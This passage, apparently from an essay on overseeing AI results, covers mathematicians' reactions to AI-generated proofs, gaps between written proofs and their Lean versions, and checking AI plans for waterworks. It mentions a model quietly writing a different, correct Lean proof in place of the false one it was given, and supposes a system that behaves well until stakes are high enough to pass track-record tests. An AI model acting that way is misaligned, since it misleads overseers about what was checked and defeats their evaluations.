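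Mathematicians disagree about the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help people judge how far to trust the unchecked results. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a person who had proved the result about the Riemann hypothesis would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

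Others object that a correct proof isn't enough. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When the writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about one of the prominent results, the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell which of the two systems is mistaken. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the mathematician Terence Tao shared a statement from the Association for Human Mathematics that urged researchers to stop working with OpenAI and to put human understanding back at the centre of the subject. Understanding is much of the point for mathematicians, but an overseer who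 only needs to know whether a bridge calculation is right can manage with less of it.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checked in Lean may not match the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't match. At one point, the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean needs five. At another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

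A simple example from the same study shows how this can happen. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. (At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, but p(0) is 1.) The model instead wrote a correct proof using the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check on the written proof would have wrongly concluded that it was sound.

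Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code hardly matters to an overseer who wants only the theorem, but it matters to someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof, because Lean may never have checked that step.

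Proof checkers can't verify that a theorem states what people meant. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, and 1/0 also equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that only looks like the one they had in mind. A system can then prove it for the wrong reason, and the checker will accept the proof. People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it relies on, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

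Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because a text may be ambiguous in ways that a program can't always resolve. A careful specialist can still translate a particular statement correctly, just as engineers can test a particular program even though no method can predict what every program will do.

Formal checking is also getting faster. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that on 18 October OpenAI's models proved a 1991 conjecture about waves, and that a Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. But when the company announced that a model had settled part of a famous problem in particle physics, it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. On 29 October mathematicians discussed such announcements at the Royal Society in London, where Kevin Buzzard,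 a Lean specialist at Imperial College, complained that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

### Plans for the physical world

A plan to rebuild a waterworks has no equivalent of Lean. A computer can check whether the plan is safe according to a model of the pipes, as the engineer did with her 40 valves, but not whether the model matches the real pipes. If somebody laid a pipe in 1950 and never recorded it, the polynomial g may equal 0 for a setting that poisons the town.

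Software engineers already have this problem with programs that have formal proofs. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems, which keep data consistent across many computers, and found 16 bugs, none of them in the parts the proofs covered. The bugs came from false assumptions, many of them about how the proved parts would interact with the rest of the software. The proofs were still useful because engineers didn't need to search the proved parts for bugs.

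Debate may help here because a rival system can name the fact that needs checking. If the rival says there is an unrecorded pipe under Mill Street, the engineer can send someone to dig. She doesn't need to know how the rival worked this out, because digging will show whether the pipe is there. This works only if the rival knows about the pipe and has a reason to mention it, and if someone can check the fact in time. A quick check like this could not settle a dispute about whether a new water treatment will cause cancer in thirty years.

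She can check the system's predictions by keeping a record of how they turn out. If the system says that each of a thousand valve changes has a 2% chance of causing a leak, about twenty of them should cause one. Such records are much less useful for judging the risk of disasters. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fatal error is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 similar changes without a fatal error, and a system that behaved well only until the stakes were high enough could pass that test. Trials also don't reveal every harm, as in the air conditioner example.

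She can also refuse a plan with permanent effects if it rests on a claim nobody can test. A company that wants her approval then has a reason to come back with a plan she can try out on one street.
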